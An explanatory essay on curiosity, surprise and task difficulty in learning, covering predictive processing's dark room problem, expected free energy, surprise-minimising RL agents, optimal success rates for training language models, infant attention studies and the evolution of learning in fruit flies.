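*The Dark Room Problem*, a 2020 paper by the psychologists Sun and Firestone, applies the objection to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimise its prediction error. On these theories, hunger wouldn't necessarily drive a person out of the room, because hunger in a quiet room is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who noted that someone lying still could foresee getting steadily hungrier and then dying.

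Sun and Firestone accept that a built-in prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" would make the agent leave a dark room, but they worry that adding such predictions could explain any behaviour. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by reinforcement, held that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation is either false or trivially true. Sun and Firestone think "we dance because we predict we won't stay still" has the same problem.

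Another question is why predictions should lead to action at all. In predictive processing, a thirsty person predicts that they will drink water, then drinks to make the prediction true. They could also remove the mismatch between prediction and reality by dropping the prediction, which may be easier than finding water. The theory could treat the prediction as impossible to revise, but people who are fasting or on hunger strike do seem to revise it.

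Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, replied that useful predictions are optimistic. The body keeps predicting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and the gap between prediction and reality drives the search for food. Each prediction has a precision, the agent's confidence in it, which determines how easily evidence can change it. Some bodily predictions are precise from birth, while others gain precision through habit or from other people. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have higher precision than signals from the body. This reply assumes that an organism's body and surroundings fix its starting expectations. The three argue that once a theorist has specified these expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-run prediction error, so the theory is testable.

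In their rejoinder *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that all the body's predictions come true, but still doubt that anyone would stay. Predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes could be added to the theory, but Sun and Firestone argue that this brings desires back under another name, because a prediction is optimistic only if the person wants it to come true. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem for the theory. People who expect to drink too much on a night out may ask their friends to watch them, whereas an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions should drink more.

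Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that an agent can accept more surprise now to have less later. To predict its sensations far into the future, it needs to know how its world works, so it leaves the room to find out. This assumes a long planning horizon and a world with something useful to learn. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has said how long the horizon is. They also point out that people replay favourite songs, and that terminally ill patients take trips they have long dreamed of, though neither activity will do much to improve their future predictions.

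Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of poetry reading or rollercoaster riding. These examples are stronger evidence against a theory of every human motive than against the narrower claim that an agent minimising its long-run surprise would explore. The narrower claim has a formula that can be examined.

### Expected free energy

Seth and colleagues rely on expected free energy, the free energy an agent can expect in the future if it follows a given policy. For one future moment under policy π, Bruineberg and colleagues write it as

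G(π) = KL(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))].

Q(o | π) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe, P(o) is now the distribution of observations it prefers, and s is the hidden state of the world. The first term, the risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second term, the ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observation would still be if the agent knew the state, averaged over the states it expects. The agent gives each policy a probability proportional to e^(−G), so it favours policies with low expected free energy.

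Writing out the KL divergence reveals a reward for information:

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − {H(Q(o | π)) − E[H(P(o | s))]}.

The part in braces is the total uncertainty about the observation minus its irreducible part. This difference is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. The agent therefore minimises its expected surprise, measured against its preferences, minus this expected information gain.

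Suppose an agent can sit in the dark or watch one of two windows. The first window is always red or always green, depending on a fact the agent doesn't know. The second turns red or green at random. The table gives the expected free energy of each choice, in bits, for three sets of preferences.

| Choice | No preference (1/3 each) | Prefers colour (dark 0.02, red 0.49, green 0.49) | Prefers darkness (dark 0.8, red 0.1, green 0.1) |
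|---|---|---|---|
| Sit in the dark | 1.58 | 5.64 | 0.32 |
| Watch the informative window | 0.58 | 0.03 | 2.32 |
| Watch the random window | 1.58 | 1.03 | 3.32 |

An agent without preferences chooses the informative window. The random window attracts it no more than the dark does, so a noisy television would not trap it. Once the agent knows the fact, the informative window scores 1.58, the same as the other options, and the agent has no reason to choose one over another. An agent that strongly prefers darkness stays in the dark, however much it could learn elsewhere. Expected free energy gives an agent a reason to explore, but preferences can outweigh it.

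Bruineberg and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a target on an 8 × 8 grid while avoiding closed squares, which it could recognise only by stepping on them. Each trial lasted 16 moves. In the first trial, the agent went straight to the target and then explored the area around it instead of staying put. By the third trial, it had found the shortest open path but still explored nearby. From the fourth trial on, it followed the path without exploring, since it had little uncertainty left to resolve there.

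Active-inference researchers use "novelty" to mean information about the rules of the world, as distinct from information about its current state. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, tested how much the distinction matters. In one task, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid could leave for a fixed reward or first collect rocks, each equally likely to be good or bad. It could check a rock from a distance, but the reading was noisy and useful only for what it revealed. An agent whose objective included novelty checked the rocks, collected 98.7% of the good ones and earned an average of 4.01. Four agents without the novelty term, including one that used the rest of the information-seeking objective, went straight to the exit and earned 1.00.

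Seth and colleagues say that the information-seeking terms arise naturally from the mathematics rather than being added ad hoc. Nuijten and colleagues prove that expected free energy amounts to ordinary free energy plus a specific set of entropy terms. Minimising ordinary free energy over imagined futures does not by itself make an agent gather information, so the reply to the dark-room problem also assumes that organisms minimise expected free energy.

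Even the full quantity may produce an agent that explores little. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) placed an agent in a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. Its only preference was to avoid running out of energy, and it could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it. With nearly deterministic choices, the agent settled beside one source and lived a long time. When the researchers made its choices more random, it explored more and died sooner.

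For comparison, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote built an agent that maximises the variety of its future actions and has no preferences. It travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for an active-inference agent with a similar lifespan. The active-inference agent's behaviour resembles life in Sun and Firestone's well-equipped room. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active-inference agents to explore more widely in richer worlds, because the only uncertainty in the world they tested was about the food.

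### SMiRL, an agent without built-in expectations

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, took the idea of minimising surprise without the inherited preferences. Their agent, whose name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, learns what is normal from its own experience:

1. At the start of each episode, it discards its record of past states and starts a new one.
2. After each action, it receives the reward r = log p(s), where p(s) is the probability its model gives to the new state s, based on the states it has visited so far in the episode.
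3. It adds the new state to the record and refits the model.
4. It passes the model's parameters to its policy, along with the state and the time. The policy can then learn to take actions that make future states more familiar.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.

In the simplest version, the model treats each part of the state separately. If a square of a Tetris board has been empty in nine of ten frames, the agent receives a reward of ln 0.9 = −0.11 for that square if it is empty again and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if it is full.

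In Tetris, the agent learned to play almost perfectly without seeing the score. By the end of training it had stopped losing games, as had an agent trained with a penalty for losing. Clearing rows avoids surprise because it keeps the board looking much the same, whereas a board that fills up keeps changing. Agents that sought novelty, using Pathak's curiosity features or random network distillation (RND), built ever more varied piles of blocks and played worse as training went on.

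SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, to jump forward on a treadmill and to stay on a pedestal while the researchers pushed it and threw objects at it. Novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal because falling in new ways led to many new states.

All these worlds disrupt the agent whatever it does. Blocks fall and enemies shoot, so it can keep its states familiar only by acting skilfully, whereas in a static maze it could stand still. Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states visited by SMiRL, by a novelty-seeking agent using RND, and by an agent that acted at random. The table shows how far the first two differed from the random agent.

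| Environment | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, Take Cover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris and the Doom scenarios, acting at random already produces about as much variety as seeking novelty, and only SMiRL changes the amount of variety much. In the Atari game Berzerk, seeking novelty makes the large difference instead. Berseth and colleagues therefore expect SMiRL to do badly on most Atari games, although Assault and Space Invaders resembled Tetris on this measure.

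SMiRL can learn to search, but it may need an extra incentive to explore during training. In a haunted-house maze, enemies chase the agent until it finds a safe room behind doors that move between episodes. The best policy accepts more surprise early on, while the agent looks for the doors, so that it faces much less later. Seth and colleagues predict this behaviour from long-run minimisation. But SMiRL alone did not explore enough during training to reach the safe room, and it learned this policy only when the researchers added a bonus for rarely visited states. A novelty bonus also improved its walking on the treadmill, but made no difference on the cliff and the pedestal because SMiRL had already found good solutions there.

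### Choosing whether to seek or avoid surprise

If disruptive worlds reward avoiding surprise and static worlds reward seeking it, an agent could find out which kind it is in. Hugessen and colleagues built one that treats the choice as a two-armed bandit. At the start of each episode, a UCB rule picks one of two rewards, log p(s) or −log p(s), and the agent trains on it for that episode. The bandit then receives the feedback signal

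f = |H(episode) − H(random)| / H(random),

where H(episode) is the entropy of the agent's model of the states it visited and H(random) is the average for an agent that acts at random. The signal measures how much control the agent has over the variety of its experience, in either direction. If the random agent's entropy is 10, an episode with an entropy of 4 scores 0.6 and one with an entropy of 12 scores 0.2, so the bandit would lean towards avoiding surprise.

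In the static maze, the adaptive agent settled on seeking surprise and consistently found the exit, while an agent that always avoided surprise stood still. In Tetris, it settled on avoiding surprise and played as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward. On a 32 × 32 grid of randomly moving butterflies, where each catch removes a source of disorder, it again avoided surprise and caught more than half of them. An agent that always sought surprise learned to leave the butterflies alone.

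However, the signal tracks control, which may have nothing to do with the task. When Hugessen and colleagues packed the large grid with butterflies, an agent moving at random already caught many of them. The adaptive agent could differ more from the random agent by avoiding butterflies than by catching them, so it avoided them and scored poorly. At moderate densities it kept switching between the two rewards. In simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, it did about as well as an agent trained on the score. In similar versions of Seaquest and Space Invaders, playing well hardly changed the entropy of the states an agent visited, so controlling that entropy was a poor guide to good play.

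### PRIME, one reward for both

Switching between rewards also changes what the agent is trying to learn, which can make learning unstable. PRIME, the proposal in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, uses a single reward instead:

U = information gain − λ × irreducible uncertainty.

Both terms concern the next state, given the agent's action, and λ sets how strongly the agent avoids randomness. Suppose λ = 0.5. A lamp that is either always on or always off is worth 1 bit if the agent doesn't know which, and a lamp that the agent knows is always on is worth 0. A lamp that is on at random half the time is worth −0.5 bits. The agent should look at the unknown lamp first. Once it knows that lamp's state, both predictable lamps are worth 0, and it should only avoid the random one. The same formula therefore makes the agent explore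 while it can still learn and avoid surprise afterwards.

The formula penalises random outcomes but not variety, so an agent that knows a maze gains nothing by standing still or by walking around.

The implementation is cruder than the formula. The researchers first estimated information gain from disagreement among five networks, but the networks became so alike that the estimate fell to almost zero. They replaced it with a bonus based on visit counts, proportional to tanh²(1/√(n + 1)) after n visits. Before scaling by a constant, the bonus is 0.58 for a new state and action and 0.01 after 99 visits. The penalty depends on the estimated variance of the outcome, and the agent ignores it if the next few steps lead somewhere new. To keep the learning target steady, the agent freezes the reward's components for a period before updating them.

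The researchers tested PRIME on the small versions of Hugessen and colleagues' two grids, Butterflies and Maze, with 100-step episodes and the same settings in both. They averaged the results over 15 runs. The Maze column gives the highest share of episodes in which the agent reached the exit, measured over any 20 consecutive episodes.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Maze, best success rate |
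|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement among several models | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

SMiRL failed in the maze, and the disagreement agent did worse than random with the butterflies. PRIME did reasonably well in both, but so did RND, which has no term for avoiding surprise. RND did slightly worse than PRIME on Butterflies and better in the maze. The researchers attribute RND's success to the uniform noise in these grids, where prediction error is a good stand-in for information gain.

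The Butterflies result is also weak evidence that PRIME learns to avoid irreducible surprise. The agent keeps separate visit counts for each number of butterflies still alive, so each catch makes familiar positions count as new. The researchers say PRIME acted as a novelty seeker there, with the falling number of butterflies as its main source of novelty. The look-ahead rule cancelled the penalty for randomness in 70% of training batches on Butterflies and 94% in the maze.

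PRIME's success in the maze did not last either. By the end of training, it reached the exit in only 4% of episodes. The other agents without a task reward also declined, while the agent trained on the task reward kept reaching the exit in 14 of 15 runs. The researchers expected a decline because little reward remains once the agent knows the maze, and they suggest using PRIME to prepare an agent for a later task. They have not yet tested it against Hugessen and colleagues' adaptive agent. PRIME would also need a replacement for its visit counts before it could work from images.

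## How hard should the next task be for an agent to learn most?

An agent can also learn from whether it succeeds or fails at a task. If it succeeds with probability p, the entropy of the result is highest at p = 50%, where it is 1 bit. It falls to 0.61 bits at 85% and 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which also peaks at 50%. Both measures are zero for tasks the agent always solves or never solves.

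The entropy of the result limits how much the agent can learn from the result alone. An agent that also sees the correct answer can learn more than 1 bit, even from a task it was sure to fail. The best difficulty therefore depends on how the agent learns, and researchers have derived an optimal success rate of 50% for some learners and 85% for others.

### Learning from rewards works best near 50%

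Language models that practise mathematics or programming usually learn by a policy-gradient method. The model attempts a question several times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to r − p, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's success rate on that question. At a success rate of 50%, r − p is +0.5 for a correct attempt and −0.5 for a wrong one. At 99%, it is only +0.01 for a correct attempt. At 0% or 100%, it is 0 for every attempt, so the attempts don't change the model.

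*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on learning from this. For a small training step, the model's expected improvement is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which under the paper's assumptions is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the model.

Suppose an agent knows one right method and one wrong one, and picks the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the only number that training changes. Its expected reward is p, which rises with z at the rate p(1 − p). A training step with learning rate η therefore raises z by ηp(1 − p) and p by about η[p(1 − p)]². This improvement is largest at a success rate of 50%, where it is 0.0625η, and falls to about 0.0001η at 1% or 99%.

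GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method, doesn't have this preference because it divides r − p by the standard deviation of the results, √(p(1 − p)). At a success rate of 99%, a rare failure then counts for about −10 instead of −0.99, and the limit no longer depends on p. Foster and colleagues note that several attempts to reproduce a DeepSeek reasoning model worked much better without the division.

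### Learning a two-choice task works best near 85%

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, considered an agent that must sort each stimulus into one of two classes. For example, it might judge whether a patch of dots is drifting left or right. Let Δ be the strength of the true evidence. The agent perceives Δ plus random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and it answers wrongly when the noise outweighs the evidence. If its skill is β = 1/σ, its error rate is

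F(−βΔ),

where F(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Learning raises β, and the error rate falls with β at the rate

Δ × φ(βΔ),

where φ is the height of the curve. This rate is zero when there is no evidence, because skill cannot help, and close to zero when the evidence is strong, because the agent is already nearly always right. To find the peak, differentiate with respect to Δ and set the result to zero:

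φ(βΔ) × (1 − β²Δ²) = 0, so βΔ = 1.

The agent therefore learns most from a stimulus whose evidence equals the standard deviation of the agent's noise. The error rate there is F(−1), or 15.87%, and the success rate is 84.13%, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85%.

As the agent improves, σ shrinks, so the stimuli must get harder to keep the success rate constant. If the success rate stays constant, skill grows roughly as the square root of training time. If the difficulty stays fixed, skill grows only about as the square root of the logarithm of time, because the agent soon finds nearly every stimulus easy.

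The derivation assumes a choice between two classes, noise that follows a bell curve, and learning by gradient descent on the error rate, one stimulus at a time. It also assumes that learning shrinks the noise without changing its shape. The best success rate falls to 82% with Laplacian noise and 75% with Cauchy noise, both of which produce extreme values more often. A Bayesian learner with perfect memory has no such optimum, because it reaches the same beliefs from a given set of examples in any order.

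Wilson and colleagues checked the rule in three simulations. In one, a small neural network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, or as high or low, while the trainer held its error rate at a fixed level between 5% and 30%. The network was most accurate on new digits when it got about 85% of its training examples right, and accuracy differed by around 10% between the best and worst settings. They did not test the rule on people or animals.

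### Why the two answers do not conflict

In a two-choice task, an agent that knows nothing still succeeds half the time, so a 50% success rate means the stimulus gives it no usable evidence. Each result carries one bit of surprise but teaches the agent nothing, like a lamp that switches on and off at random. A guess at an open-ended mathematics question is almost never right, so a model that solves one half the time already has some relevant skill to build on.

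Skill also enters the two calculations differently. In the dots task it multiplies the evidence, so the same gain in skill adds less evidence when the stimulus is weaker. If the probability of success were instead F(skill − difficulty), a small gain in skill would help most when skill equaled difficulty, at a success rate of 50%. The table shows the speed of learning for the agent with two methods and for the agent that judges dots, each as a share of its own maximum.

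| Success rate | Entropy of the result (bits) | Agent with two methods | Agent that judges dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 0.81 | 56% | 89% |
| 85% | 0.61 | 26% | 100% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 4% | 70% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.2% | 26% |

Neither figure is a universal target for training. A designer would need to know how well guessing would do in the task and what feedback the agent gets.

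### Picking tasks the agent sometimes solves

Simulated robots can practise on endless randomly generated levels, but many are too easy or impossible. Designers often try to pick levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. Calculating regret exactly would require already having the best possible agent, so designers estimate it. In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues tested two common estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task. One tended to rise slightly with the agent's success rate, and the other was often high on levels the agent had already mastered.

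Their alternative scores each level by p(1 − p), which they call learnability. They read p as the chance of a useful success and 1 − p as the room for improvement. With the default settings, the method works as follows:

1. Run the agent on 5,000 random levels and calculate p(1 − p) for each.
2. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest scores.
3. Train for 50 updates, drawing half of each batch from these levels and half at random.
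4. Repeat with a new set of random levels.

Rutherford and colleagues compared learnability sampling with training on random levels alone and with two established ways of choosing levels, Prioritised Level Replay and ACCEL. For one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates over 10,000 solvable test levels, but learnability sampling did better on the levels where each agent was weakest. When four robots trained together, learnability sampling beat all the other methods, and the two established methods did no better than random levels. Learnability sampling also beat the others on the worst levels of a standard maze task, though most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes.

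Choosing the levels an agent fails most often worked as well, but only when the researchers removed the impossible ones first. Otherwise, training filled up with unsolvable levels. Learnability sampling avoids these levels automatically because the agent's success rate on them, p, is 0.

Learnability can still be misleading if outcomes are random. An agent guessing coin tosses will always succeed about half the time, so the task keeps the highest possible learnability score, whereas a reward for learning progress would fall towards zero. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

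Foster and colleagues applied the same score to language models. Before each training step, the model attempts every question in a pool eight times, then trains only on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p). They compared this with ordinary training, which favours no question, on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K school problems, and ORZ57K a mix from several sources. PPO and VinePPO are policy-gradient methods that keep the dependence on p.

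| Method | Questions | Ordinary training | With learnability | Speed-up in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

The percentages are accuracies on test questions, and the speed-up is how much sooner the model matched the best result of ordinary training. The time saved is smaller, because the extra attempts lengthened each PPO step from 220 to 280 seconds. Suitable questions also became scarcer as the model improved. With VinePPO on GSM8K, the model eventually solved nearly 95% of the training questions, so the researchers had to double the size of the pool.

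Some developers favour harder questions instead. *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a rule, used for the Chinese model Kimi k1.5, that makes questions with lower pass rates more likely to be selected. The paper objects that models often make no correct attempts at very hard questions, and proposes matching difficulty to the model's current ability.

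### Agents that write their own tasks

An agent eventually runs out of suitable questions in a fixed set, so some developers train a model to write more. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes programming tasks and solves them, and running the code shows whether an answer is right.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did this for mathematics without any outside check on the answers. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the Challenger's reward is

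1 − 2 × |a − 1/2|,

where a is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is 1 if five answers match, 0.4 if eight match and 0 if all ten do. A penalty discourages near-duplicate questions. The Solver then trains on questions with three to seven matching answers, treating the most common answer as correct, and the cycle repeats.

After three rounds with a trained Challenger, a model with 4 billion parameters raised its average score on mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9. With an untrained Challenger, it reached only 45.0. A model with 8 billion parameters rose from 48.6 to 53.7 with the trained Challenger and to 52.1 with the untrained one, so about two-thirds of its gain did not depend on teaching the Challenger to aim for the right difficulty. In a separate test on the smaller model, removing the three-to-seven filter lowered its scores by 1.7 points in mathematics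 and 4.5 in general reasoning.

The gains did not last. The smaller model's score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in a fourth round of one experiment, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. As the questions became harder, the most common answer was right less often, so the Solver was increasingly learning from wrong answers. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

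R-Zero measures how often a Solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct. Half the answers may agree because the question is at the right level or because it is ambiguous. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several Solvers, which can help separate ignorance from noise. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that uncertainty shows how confused a Solver is, but not whether a question would teach it to use a tool, such as one for examining an image. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the approach to agents that search for information, with a question-writer that learns from the Solver's results. Its agents matched or beat strong agents trained on curated questions.

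### Repairing the world where the agent fails

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction* that adjusting task difficulty to the agent's success rate is now a common strategy for agents built on language models. But a success rate of zero is hard to interpret, because the task may be too difficult or the world may be broken.

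In *Echoverse* (2026), Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft deal with both problems. They built imitation applications for email, banking, travel booking and other work, so that an agent could practise without touching real accounts. When an agent fails, other programs inspect the application, its source code and its database to find out whether the task was possible. In the booking application, a faulty control for the number of guests had blocked many bookings. Repairing it raised the share of those bookings an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. Over two rounds of such repairs, the success rate of a model trained on the application rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. Each round had its own tasks, so the change in tasks may explain part of the rise.

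The project also designs practice tasks around an agent's specific weaknesses. An agent that struggled with date pickers trained on 100 versions of them, and its success on unfamiliar designs rose from 34% to 54%. But practice in a simplified world can make an agent worse at real tasks. Training on short, self-contained tasks lowered success on a live recipe website from 80% to 75%, while training on tasks with dependent steps raised it to 85%. This comparison covered only two websites, with a few dozen tasks each.

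For reinforcement learning, Pandya and colleagues had the starting model attempt each task four times and kept the tasks it solved one, two or three times. A task the model solves 50% of the time has an 88% chance of passing this filter, compared with 48% for a task it solves 85% of the time and 4% for one it solves 99% of the time. Training on 353 such tasks raised the average score on separate tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. The researchers did not compare this with training on unfiltered tasks, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

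### Do people prefer the middle?

Psychologists proposed an ideal middle level of stimulation long before engineers trained agents on one. In the 1960s and 1970s, Daniel Berlyne argued that novelty, complexity, surprise and uncertainty all raise arousal, or general alertness. In his theory, moderate arousal is pleasant but too much is unpleasant, so pleasure rises and then falls as a stimulus becomes less familiar. Berlyne also distinguished exploration that relieves boredom from exploration that resolves a particular uncertainty.

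The theory was hard to test without a way to measure complexity independently of people's reactions. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, measured complexity as surprise. They showed infants aged 7 and 8 months 42 animated displays, in which a box repeatedly rose to reveal either a toy or nothing. The probability that the toy appeared was fixed within each display but differed between displays. Each display continued until the infant looked away for more than a second. The researchers calculated how surprising each event was using an ideal learner that saw the same events.

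Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, the surprise of an event with a probability of 42%. The effect was small, as an increase of one standard deviation in squared surprise multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.05 (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, with three boxes that each hid a different toy, the multiplier was 1.31, or 1.43 when the ideal learner also tracked which event tended to follow which.

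Later work gives mixed support. In *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, infants looked more at a target object when a sequence of signals was partly predictable than when it was identical or completely unpredictable. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites evidence that children and adults also favour medium complexity. But *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration* reports that Addyman and Mareschal found infants simply looked longer at more complex sequences. In *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes*, the number of edges in a scene affected how long older infants looked, apparently because they preferred more complex scenes, but it had no clear effect on younger infants or toddlers.

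A preference that keeps rising with complexity does not refute Berlyne's theory, because the stimuli may not have been complex enough to reach the point where interest falls. The theory is therefore hard to disprove unless researchers predict that point in advance, and the point seems to move. The paper on natural scenes cites earlier studies in which infants preferred more complex patterns as they got older. This fits the idea that the best difficulty rises with skill, although these studies measured looking, not learning.

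Medium surprise is also an incomplete guide to what infants should learn from. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* argues that preferences for novelty, surprise and medium complexity are not enough for efficient learning, partly because a child who sought only surprise could get stuck on the noisy-television problem. Lancaster and Wass report in *Finding order in chaos* that infants in unfamiliar settings prefer to learn from people who behave predictably, and suggest that a predictable partner in a new place may provide about the right amount of surprise overall.

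## How unpredictable must the world be before learning pays?

Learning costs time, energy and mistakes, so an animal or machine with a good enough fixed response may do better without it. Suppose an agent makes the same kind of choice N times in its life and earns 1 for each right answer. A fixed response is right with probability q. A learner is right with probability r, but it pays a cost c for being able to learn. Over a lifetime, the fixed agent earns qN and the learner earns rN − c, so learning pays when

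r − q > c/N.

With r = 0.9, c = 1 and N = 10, the right-hand side is 0.1, and learning is worthwhile only if q is below 0.8. This limit rises to 0.89 if the agent makes 100 choices instead of ten, and falls to 0.4 if it makes only two. When there are two options, the better fixed response is right at least half the time, so an agent that chooses only twice should never learn.

The entropy of whether the fixed response succeeds is 0.72 bits at q = 0.8 and 0.50 bits at q = 0.89. The amount of unpredictability at which learning becomes worthwhile therefore depends on how much the agent gives up to learn and how often it uses what it learns. Entropy alone also doesn't determine whether learning is worthwhile. When a fair coin decides the right answer, q is 0.5, but r is also 0.5 for every learner, so learning brings no benefit.

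Some burdens of learning recur, such as the energy an animal spends to store each new memory. If they reduce the benefit of each use by d, learning is worthwhile when r − q exceeds c/N + d. A long life makes c/N small but doesn't change d, so learning is never worthwhile if d is greater than r − q.

### Change between lifetimes and regularity within them

Biologists have long explained learning as an adaptation to a changing world. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued that the world must also be regular enough within a learner's lifetime for past experience to be a guide.

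For example, an insect might lay eggs ten times, each time on one of two fruits, only one of which suits its young. The fruit that was right last time is right again with probability w. A learner picks its first fruit at random, finds out which was right, and then always picks the fruit that was right last time. Its first choice is right half the time and each of the other nine is right with probability w, so its expected share of right choices is r = (0.5 + 9w)/10. If learning takes away the benefit of one right choice, the learner's advantage per choice must exceed 0.1.

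| When the right fruit changes | Fixed response (q) | Learner (r) | Advantage | Does learning pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, in any generation | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | No |
| Only between generations, at random | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Also within a lifetime, 10% of the time | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Also within a lifetime, 40% of the time | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.09 | No |
| At random before every choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |

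Learning doesn't help at either end of the table. It helps most in the second row, where the insect hatches with 1 bit of uncertainty and a single try removes all of it, just as one look is enough to tell whether a lamp is always on or always off. The last row has ten times as much entropy per lifetime, but none of it is learnable. *Nematode mind* gives a similar rule for animals in general, which is that learning suits conditions that vary on a fine scale, particularly within a generation, but remain fairly predictable.

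Regular and irregular variation can affect evolution differently, even when the amount of variation is the same. In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) kept nine populations of fruit flies for 11 generations. Three lived at a constant 27 °C. Three went through the same cycle of eight temperature steps between 21 °C and 33 °C every day. The last three had the same eight steps, but the researchers reshuffled their order every week. After two generations in identical conditions, which removed the direct effects of the parents' surroundings, flies from the regular cycle survived better and flies from the reshuffled one laid fewer eggs. The experiment supports only this general point about adaptation, because the researchers measured survival and egg-laying but not learning.

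### Certainty of the best action and reliability of experience

Models of learning use the word "change" inconsistently, as Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) found when they compared them in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*. Dunlap and Stephens had earlier replaced the word with two quantities: certainty, which is how often the same action is best, and reliability, which is how often experience points to the best action.

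Suppose action A is best with probability f, which is at least 0.5, and action B is best otherwise. Experience identifies the best action with probability ρ. If experience points to A, the agent should choose A whether it learns or not. If experience points to B, Bayes' rule makes the odds in favour of B

(1 − f)ρ : f(1 − ρ).

B is the better bet only if ρ is greater than f. Without a cost, an agent should learn when the reliability of experience exceeds the certainty of the best action. This is the payoff threshold with ρ in place of r and f in place of q.

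Even informative experience can therefore be useless. If A is the best option 90% of the time and experience correctly indicates the best option 80% of the time, the mutual information between experience and the best option is 0.10 bits. But when experience points to B, the probability that B is best rises only from 10% to 31%, so the agent still chooses A and gains nothing from having learned.

For her doctorate, which Stephens supervised, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) varied the certainty of the best action and the reliability of experience for fruit flies across 30 generations. In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, she found that whether learning or non-learning evolved depended on the combination of the two, as the model predicts.

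In a second experiment, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested which cues flies would learn about. Over 40 generations, populations lived with every combination of reliable and unreliable odours and colours. Flies from worlds with reliable odours learned better about odours than about colours, and flies from worlds with reliable colours did the opposite. Dunlap told her university's blog that the key variable was the statistical reliability of the link between stimulus, action and consequence (UMSL, 2014). Both kinds of fly were exposed to colours and odours, but only a cue that predicted something favoured better learning.

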